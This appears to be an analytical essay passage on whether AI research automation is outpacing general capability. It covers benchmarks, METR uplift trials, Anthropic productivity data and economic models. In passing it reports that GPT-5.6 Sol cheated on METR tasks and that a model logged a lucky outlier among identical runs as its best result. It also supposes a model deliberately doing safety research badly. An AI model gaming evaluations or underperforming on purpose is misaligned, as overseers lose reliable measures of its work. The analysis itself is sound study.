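Sol's four scores average 47.3%, about ten points below its index, so the index can't be their simple average. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, has a slightly higher index than GPT-5.5 despite scoring lower on three of the four tests. Either debugging is weighted much more heavily than the other three tests or the index includes other tests. The 16-point rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol shows that Sol is better at this kind of work, but the size of the rise means little without the index's formula.

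OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 78.05% on research debugging, a test of 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. That score is equivalent to 32 bugs, compared with 28 for Sol. OpenAI considers this still too low to meet the "High" level of self-improvement capability in its safety rules. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT, but OpenAI warns that tuning a small training run doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and operate a very large one.

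Anthropic's test of speeding up training code is similar to NanoGPT, but its results look very different. The speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, doubling roughly every two and a half months. By June it had reached 69.61 times with Claude Mythos 5, according to Data Science Dojo, which takes the figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That is a slower pace, doubling about every five months, but two results two months apart are weak evidence of a slowdown.

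Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as superhuman at optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. But on NanoGPT, Sol cut the training time by about 10%, compared with 72% for the best human solution.

Part of this contradiction comes from the units, which can make the same year of progress look as if it is growing rapidly or levelling off. OpenAI scores the fraction of time saved, while Anthropic reports the speed-up. If the starting code takes time $t_0$ and the new code takes $t$, OpenAI's score is $1 - t/t_0$ and Anthropic's is $t_0/t$. On OpenAI's scale, Anthropic's results would have risen from 66% to 98% and would now be almost flat. On Anthropic's scale, Sol's NanoGPT result is a speed-up of 1.1 times, compared with 3.6 times for the best human solution.

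The human baselines also differ. Anthropic compares Claude with one researcher working for part of a day, while OpenAI compares its models with the best solution anyone has found. A model could beat the first baseline and fall short of the second on the same task. One starting program may also have been more inefficient than the other, leaving more room for improvement.

### Mathematics and other sciences

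The fairest comparison tests the same models on AI research and on other work. OpenAI's announcements and system card make this possible for three successive models. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which, in Tier 4, are research-level.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging AI research | 50.0% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (revised) | 72.5% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
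| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.6% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Life-science research (LifeSciBench) | 50.4% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 99.9% |

Research debugging improved at both steps. It gained more points than mathematics at the first step and fewer at the second, and it gained more than life-science research at both. The table gives no evidence that AI research alone is lagging. The other skills also have no typical rate of improvement to compare it with, since one went from a near-zero score to a near-perfect one in a single release while another barely changed.

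Points near the top of a percentage scale are harder to gain than points in the middle. The formula behind the ECI offers a partial correction. It implies that

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha(C - D)$$

where *p* is the expected score and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. The quantity on the left is called the log-odds. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, it rose by 0.77 in research debugging and 0.62 in mathematics. From Sol to Astra, it rose by 0.50 and 2.1.

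These gains still aren't in the same units, because each test has its own slope and the debugging test's slope is unknown. But each test's slope is the same at both steps, so debugging improved about a fifth as much, relative to mathematics, at the second step as at the first. If the formula holds, this AI research skill really did lose ground to mathematics over the summer of 2026. However, the evidence is one small test, and the mathematics score of 97.6% is so close to the ceiling that one or two more failures would have made the mathematics gain considerably smaller.

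In March 2026, Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* tentatively estimated that the automation of well-defined theoretical work might lag that of experimental machine learning by six to 12 months. The best models then scored about 50% on both the easier tiers of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and Africa inferred that well-defined theoretical work was about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. The forecast was reasonable, but its weak step was to treat 50% on one test as equal to 50% on the other. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was 37.5% at the time. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the new model. Some of that increase may come from the revision of the test, but progress in mathematics had clearly not lagged behind progress in AI research.

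Astra has also contributed to mathematics outside benchmarks. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that bound to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. No AI research benchmark requires a result that the whole field has been trying and failing to get. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training come closer, but they were engineering savings on a single company's system.

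### Time horizons in different fields

Time horizons are useful for this comparison because they measure different kinds of work in the same unit, human working time. METR's 2025 study of several domains found horizons of roughly one to several hours for software, competition mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A constant lag would produce this pattern. For example, if the horizon for one skill is 64 times shorter than for another and both double every four months, the first skill will always be two years behind.

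METR's main series is the closest thing to a time horizon for AI research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's update of early 2026, calculates that the horizons in this series grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. It also reports that progress on the ECI became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Progress on the skills closest to AI research and progress on the broad average of skills therefore sped up at about the same time and by about the same factor, which is evidence against a growing gap in either direction up to the end of 2025.

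Time horizons can't extend that comparison through 2026, because the tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the newest models well. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of them. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, Sol's horizon is about 11.3 hours, according to R&D World, a trade publication. If it counts them as successes, the horizon is more than 270 hours. METR (2026) also tried discarding them, which gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) but left it without data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol wouldn't enable full automation of AI research.

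### What saturation hides

A saturated test can show only that a model is at least as good as the test requires, so scores of 95.5% on CORE-Bench and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond don't establish that models are equally good at reproducing research and answering science questions. The last few per cent may be faulty questions. Clark mentions that about 6% of the labels in one part of ImageNet, a well-known image dataset, are wrong or ambiguous. Two models that both score 95% could also differ widely on harder work of the same kind.

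Saturation also biases the choice of tests, because developers replace a research benchmark with a harder one once models solve it. OpenAI was moving away from an older software test because it was becoming saturated, and it replaced solved competitions in MLE-bench with problems from 2025 and 2026. The research tests in use are therefore the ones that models still fail, which makes the automation of research look incomplete however fast models improve at it. Mathematics also looked incomplete until the autumn of 2026, when Tier 4 had no unsolved problems left.

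### Whether one general factor explains the scores

If a single underlying ability explained nearly all differences in benchmark scores, research skill could hardly diverge from other skills. Statisticians test for this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied it to several dozen language models and standard benchmarks in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). One component captured about 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found a less unified structure, with three related factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which also suggests one strong common factor but leaves room for others.

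Few of the tests in such analyses involve AI research, but the *AI4AI-Bench* results offer a small check. *AI4AI-Bench* ranked Opus 5 first, followed by Sol, Terra and Luna. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of general capability that OpenAI and its Astra announcement both cite, puts the four in the same order. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24. In OpenAI's own tests, AI research performance matched general capability less closely. Terra beat Sol on both NanoGPT and PostTrainBench Lite, though Sol scored 83.0% on Tier 4 mathematics and Terra scored 68.3%.

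A strong general factor makes it unlikely that models' research skill will stand still while their other skills improve. It doesn't rule out a constant lag, because correlations measure whether scores move together, not how far apart their levels are. For example, children's reading and arithmetic both improve with age, so the two correlate strongly across a school, and they would even if every child's arithmetic were a year behind their reading. AI research skill could similarly trail general capability by a steady six months or two years.

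The 80% is also partly due to the range of models that Ruan and colleagues compared, from very small to very large. Almost any two skills will correlate across that range. General capability varies much less among the few best models, the ones companies would use for research, so a company's training choices can account for more of the differences between them.

### Why checkable tasks flatter the models

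Africa lists five properties that make a research task easy to automate: its results are easy to check, its goal is well specified, feedback comes quickly, there is plenty of training data, and it doesn't combine many fields. A benchmark needs a well-specified goal and results that are easy to check, and it usually gives quick feedback. Benchmarks therefore cover the parts of AI research that are easiest to automate. Developers can also train models directly on tasks with automatic scores, so models should improve faster on those tasks than in research as a whole.

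Anthropic's most ambitious test shows how much the agents' research results depend on the score. In April 2026, agents based on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to its full-size models.

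Models can also exploit luck to improve a precise score. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a lucky outlier as its new best result. A human researcher would probably recognize that such a result teaches them nothing about the code.

Mathematics benefits from checkable answers as much as AI research does, and probably more. A computer can check the answer to a FrontierMath problem at once, whereas Chi and colleagues needed up to 12 hours of training to find out whether one change to an algorithm had worked. An agent can attempt a thousand mathematical arguments in the time one such experiment takes. This may explain why mathematics moved ahead in 2026, and suggests that some of the gap comes from slow and expensive feedback in AI research rather than from weaker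 reasoning.

Tests also overstate models' ability more in AI research than in mathematics because they cover less of the work. A proof is a complete mathematical result, even if choosing the theorem took judgement, whereas a faster training script or a repaired experiment is only part of a research project. Somebody still has to decide that the experiment is worth running. Anthropic has begun to test this judgement too, but it uses another copy of Claude as the judge because there is no answer key.

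## Whether full automation of AI research needs general ability

Deciding which experiment should get a week of computing time takes judgement, and so does deciding how to rescue a late building project. If both decisions depend on the same general ability, AI systems won't be able to do all of AI research until they can also do most other skilled office work. But AI research may not need that much judgement, or may need a kind that models can learn separately. AI companies could then fully automate their research while lawyers and managers elsewhere still did much of their own work, which would put research automation ahead of general capability.

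### Why research might come first

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an agent can do it without hands or a laboratory. The same is true of bookkeeping, but not of nursing or plumbing.

A bigger difference is that much of AI research produces a score. A developer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, then use that score to choose between methods and to reward the next research agent during training. A marketing plan is harder to score because it may take a year to show any effect, and by then a rival's price cut could explain the sales figures equally well.

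AI companies also own the relevant data. Their code, internal messages and records of failed experiments show how researchers work, while a bank would hesitate to give AI companies similar data. Toner and colleagues point out that staff at these companies know their models' weaknesses and can pick tasks that avoid them. Developers know research better than any other use, so they adapt new models to it. At Toner and colleagues' workshop, one company employee described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built.

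Finally, mistakes in AI research usually do little harm. Testing a bad idea on a small model wastes a few hours of chip time, whereas a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient. The harm grows with the scale of the work, however. Anthropic describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and a flaw in a full-size training run could waste months.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that AI research breaks down into bounded tasks, such as proposing or testing a design, and that these don't require a single system with broad knowledge and goals of its own. Companies could automate the tasks one by one with specialised services. Systems that could do almost any job would then be a product of automated research, not a precondition for it.

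The research tools of 2025 and 2026, however, run on general-purpose models, the same ones people use to draft contracts and plan holidays. Drexler could still be right that research doesn't need all that breadth, but so far nobody has automated much research without it.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) puts the argument into a quantitative model. AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute grows, and research needs less effective compute than the rest of the economy's cognitive work. If the wider economy needs *r* times as much as research, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then research is ahead by

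$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

If *r* were 3 and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the lead would be just under six months. If automated research then raised growth to a hundredfold a year, the lead would fall to less than three months. Davidson's model assumes that research has the lower requirement, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. But the formula shows that a real head start could be too short for anyone outside the companies to notice.

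A reader commenting in Import AI, Clark's newsletter, takes the idea further than most, arguing that software engineering has a higher ceiling of skill and complexity than AI research does. In this view, even after AI research is fully automated, companies might need human experts to serve their models to a thousand times more users, and most software work elsewhere would still depend heavily on people.

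### Why both might arrive together

The opposing argument starts from the tasks left to people once agents write and run all the code: choosing the question, steering a project over months, and interpreting ambiguous results.

Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. All of them expected automation over the next five years to focus on work such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results, which they thought needed deep reasoning in new situations. The two most optimistic predicted that within five years agents would turn a researcher's plain-language description into a working experiment. Agents could already do much of that two years later, so most of the eight were too cautious about the pace, but they seem to have been right about which tasks would be automated first.

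The argument also needs these remaining tasks to be indispensable. They take up little of a researcher's time, but Owen describes high-level planning as crucial to a project's productivity. Economists have a model for this kind of work, the O-ring theory, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others:

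$$P(\text{useful result}) = P(\text{good question}) \times P(\text{sound experiment}) \times P(\text{correct reading})$$

A research agent that chooses a good question 20% of the time and gets each of a project's two other steps right 90% of the time would produce a useful result in about 16% of its projects. Perfecting the other two steps would raise that only to 20%, while choosing good questions 60% of the time, with the other steps still at 90%, would raise it to 49%.

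Anthropic replies, as Clark does, that AI advances mostly through methodical work and rarely through brilliant insights. A company can also make up for an agent's poor judgement by running more projects. If the agent's questions lead to useful results a third as often as a good researcher's, the company can run three times as many projects. This works well for five-minute experiments but badly for ones that occupy a whole data centre, so good judgement should stay indispensable longest for the most expensive experiments.

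The answer also depends on whether other office work requires the same abilities as AI research. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI agents, argues in *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025) that models will write nearly all code well before companies can do without engineers, because engineers also plan, weigh trade-offs and coordinate with colleagues. The company argues that a model that can do all of that could do most other jobs at a computer. Two of its founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had made a similar argument about research in Epoch AI's newsletter. They also expected most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work, which would give developers a strong reason not to concentrate on research alone.

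This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Planning and coordination skills probably carry over from one job to another, but judging which training method will work depends largely on knowledge of training methods. Many excellent researchers would be poor judges of a property deal. A model could likewise become good at choosing experiments by studying thousands of them, yet remain mediocre at running a hotel.

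The argument's last premise is that models won't pick up these abilities from practice on automatically scored tasks. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan support this premise in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

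However, a task can be open-ended because the method is unspecified or because it is unclear what counts as success, and models have improved much faster at the first kind. In the case of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Nobody had told Claude what method to use, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped. On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff gave it, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged what counted as success.

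Choosing next year's research direction is also open-ended in the other sense, because nobody can tell soon afterwards whether the choice was right. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is most plausible for this kind of task. A model can practise fixing crashes thousands of times a day, but a developer would need years to collect a few dozen examples of research programmes that succeeded or failed.

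### Direct tests of research judgement

Three tests have measured research judgement itself, each covering a different part of it.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out for a project on language models, written either by an expert or by a model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the written ideas had rated the model's as more novel. After the experiments, scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts', which eliminated the model's lead. The model could evidently write proposals that sounded better than they were. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

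*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can tell good ideas from bad before anyone tries them. The researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 such pairs and able to search for earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. General models without that training, including OpenAI's stronger o3, did no better than guessing. On pairs about language processing, the trained system got 64.4% right and human experts got 48.9%, no better than guessing.

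This is the best evidence that some research judgement is a separate skill. A model otherwise less capable than o3 learned it from a few thousand examples, and AI companies have far more examples in their own records, including unpublished failures. But the evidence covers only the choice between two methods already proposed. Coming up with a third method, or noticing that the benchmark measures the wrong thing, might be harder to teach.

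Anthropic tested its models' judgement using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had sent the session off course. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

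With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

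The two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do over a whole project. If a fraction *q* of the researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's proposal should win with probability

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

The model would break even only if *q* were about 0.68, meaning that researchers went off course in about two decisions out of three. If they did so in one decision out of four, the model would win 31% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because many decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, but it suggests that in spring 2026 the researchers still had better judgement overall.

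The judge's access to the outcomes also distorts both results. Almost any alternative looks better than a detour known to have failed, and worse than a strong move known to have worked. Nobody tested the models' proposals by carrying them out. The comparison between successive models is more reliable, because they all faced the same moments. It shows judgement improving along with other skills over those five months, at least for decisions about what to try next. The test didn't cover whether a model could have picked the right problem in the first place.

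### Who does what now

Reports of who does what inside AI companies agree with the tests. AISI noted in November 2026 that people still set the research priorities. METR studied Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how close the models are to making such contributions.

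Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development inside the company. Anthropic plans to publish the figure regularly. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude now leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"), a news item from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how the company arrived at the figure.

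Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, and people only supervise.

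By August, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5. In February, Claude had led less than 1%. If much of the work in February was just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement in ability could have moved a quarter of it across, so the steep rise doesn't have to mean an equally steep rise in ability. The ratings also came from Anthropic's own model. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the kind of access its own risk assessors have.

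The 26% is consistent with AI research being automated either before other office work or alongside it. Those who expect research to come first can point to how fast the share grew. Those who expect both together can reply that setting direction might occupy only a few of the 378 specific categories, so Claude could lead 90% of the work while people still chose every project. Anthropic put setting direction at under 10% of the work. The share for the direction-setting categories alone would help settle the question.

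OpenAI's announcement of the same month is easier to interpret. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 the company announced that it had one. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the system to handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person a few days. Gear Live objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The claim is still quite believable. Before the announcement, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

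But the definition leaves out everything the two sides disagree about. Someone else defines the task and directs the work, which lasts days, not months. Anthropic describes its employees as advancing from carrying out tasks that others specify, to designing their own approach to a given goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. OpenAI's intern belongs near the start of that progression, and Claude's work on the crashing jobs belongs in the middle.

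Cheap AI agents that can do an intern's work also make good direction more valuable. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and new projects than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and a bad choice now wastes the work of many agents instead of one person.

Researchers still disagree about whether current trends will continue until AI systems can match the labour of human AI researchers. In an interview study described in the newsletter The Attack Surface, 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear view expected them to continue that far. Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their workshop and doubt that new data will resolve it, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. More results like those of Wen and colleagues could at least test one of those assumptions, that models can learn research judgement without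 becoming better at everything else.

### Differences between areas of AI research

The parts of AI research also differ from each other as much as they differ from other office work. Improving an agent's scaffolding is close to ideal for automation because an experiment takes hours, costs little and ends in a score. Making training code faster is similar. Inventing a better pretraining algorithm also ends in a score, but researchers can't trust the score until they have tested the algorithm on larger models, which is expensive. Agents could therefore have excellent ideas for pretraining algorithms and still make slow progress.

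Some parts of safety research are also easier to automate than others. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether a monitor catches a misbehaving agent, is largely engineering. Alignment theory, which looks for general ways to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend, is much harder to automate. Models have become very good at proofs, but a correct proof doesn't establish that its assumptions describe a real AI system. Few people work on such questions, so models have few examples to learn from. Companies can also earn more from a more capable model than from a better theory of alignment. For these reasons, automation will probably speed up most capabilities research before most safety research.

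A model's willingness, as well as its skill, could separate its performance at AI research from its general ability. A model might do some safety research badly because it had ethical doubts about the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. If it scored lower on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, a lack of coding skill couldn't explain the difference. Researchers might not notice the difference unless they ran both versions.

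## How much AI speeds up researchers

A model can do a task well without saving its user much time. The task may already have been quick, or the user may spend the time saved on checking the result. In an example from March 2026, METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. The benchmark counts the rejected changes as successes, but someone would still have had to fix them.

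### The limit set by unassisted work

Amdahl's law shows how much a whole job gains when only part of it goes faster. Suppose a project takes time *T* without AI, and AI makes a fraction *f* of the work go *s* times faster. That part now takes *fT*/*s*, while the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Labour uplift is the old time divided by the new time:

$$U = \frac{T}{(1-f)T + fT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

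If 80% of the work goes 10 times faster and 20% is unchanged, uplift is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6.

If AI cuts 40 hours of a 50-hour week to 4 and leaves the other 10 unchanged, the same work takes 14 hours, an uplift of about 3.6. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the remaining 10 hours would limit uplift to 5. Doubling the AI's speed would save only two more hours and raise uplift to about 4.2, while doubling the speed of the unassisted work would save five hours and raise it to about 5.6. A model can therefore get much better at the tasks it already does while hardly speeding up its users, until it can also do some of the other tasks.

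AI also creates work. If directing the agents and reviewing their output took six hours, the week's work would take 20 hours and uplift would fall to 2.5. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, so the company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that caused past incidents on Claude's website.

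Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but in practice they do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. This is a large part of why uplift is hard to measure.

### METR's trials with developers

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds people up is to allow it on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbid it on others. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

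The slowdown is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's and many of the developers had little practice with them. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects. METR (2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates.

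The main reason is selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. In a hypothetical case, a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each by hand and one that takes 20 hours. AI shortens each of the nine by 5% and cuts the long one to two hours, saving 31% of the total time. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

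METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%. Giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that the trial had lost raised it to about 20%, under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. This is still far below what many developers report, but the reanalysis had no data on the tasks that developers never submitted.

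METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. A language model read 5,305 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings for the seven METR staff members who produced the transcripts ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, counting only tasks on which they used the agent. For someone with a factor of 13 on tasks that used to fill 30% of the week, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of only 1.4.

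### Code output at Anthropic

Most public figures on people who build foundation models, rather than open-source developers, come from Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

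The second figure is the number of lines of code the typical engineer merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

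The two figures overlap. If engineers still wrote as many lines themselves as before, eight times the output would mean that Claude wrote seven of every eight lines, or 87.5%. So the first figure adds little independent evidence of faster research once the second is known.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply a high uplift either. Before these figures came out, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that developers at a good company remain responsible for what they merge, so the guess could be right only if the quality of merged code had fallen a long way. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring 2026. That eases the concern about quality,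 but well-written code can still have little value if it does something nobody much needed.

### What staff report

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and believed it made them 50% more productive.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a smaller survey about Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests and risks. Fewer than 20 people answered. The median estimated productivity gain was 100%, an uplift of 2, but individual answers ranged from 30% to 700%. That same month Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15% to 20%. He was probably thinking of the company's overall progress, which also depends on things that coding models don't speed up.

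In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much they produced with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

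The survey results of 1.5, 2 and 4 cannot be treated as a single trend. The surveys used different groups of people, and the largest rise coincided with both a new model and a change in the question's wording.

### Speed and value

Most people find it easier to estimate how much faster a task went than how much more they achieved. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have paid for four years of work on them, so counting them as four years of progress would greatly overstate their value.

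METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and company founders. The survey tried to separate how much faster people worked with AI from how much more valuable their work became. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about the increase in value in three different ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

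Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part.

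On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had a language model estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not workers, get most of the benefit. But it suggests that respondents believe their own answers.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

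Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoids self-reports and works from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. The argument starts with a standard economic model in which research output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If coding used to fill a fraction *β* of a researcher's time, code output rises by a factor *M*, and the other work doesn't speed up at all, then uplift is

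$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half of the time spent on coding and eight times the code, this is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

That is higher than Amdahl's law would allow, since the law limits uplift to 2 when half of the work is unassisted. But the law applies only if the proportions of assisted and unassisted work stay fixed. If every project still needed its usual amount of thinking for each line of code, code output couldn't more than double either, so an eightfold rise means that researchers have changed how they work. For example, someone who used to think for a day about which of eight designs to build might now have agents build all eight.

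How well extra code can substitute for other work is unknown. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At zero, neither kind of work can replace the other, and higher values mean easier substitution. Kwa calculated what each value would imply, given that code output rose eightfold and researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
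|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes, because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time elsewhere, so only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain the eightfold output, and it would free many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time on it, and a modest speed-up would explain the same output. The cancellation is partly luck, because the effect of *σ* on uplift is roughly proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is *e*², or about 7.4, and the eightfold output is close to that.

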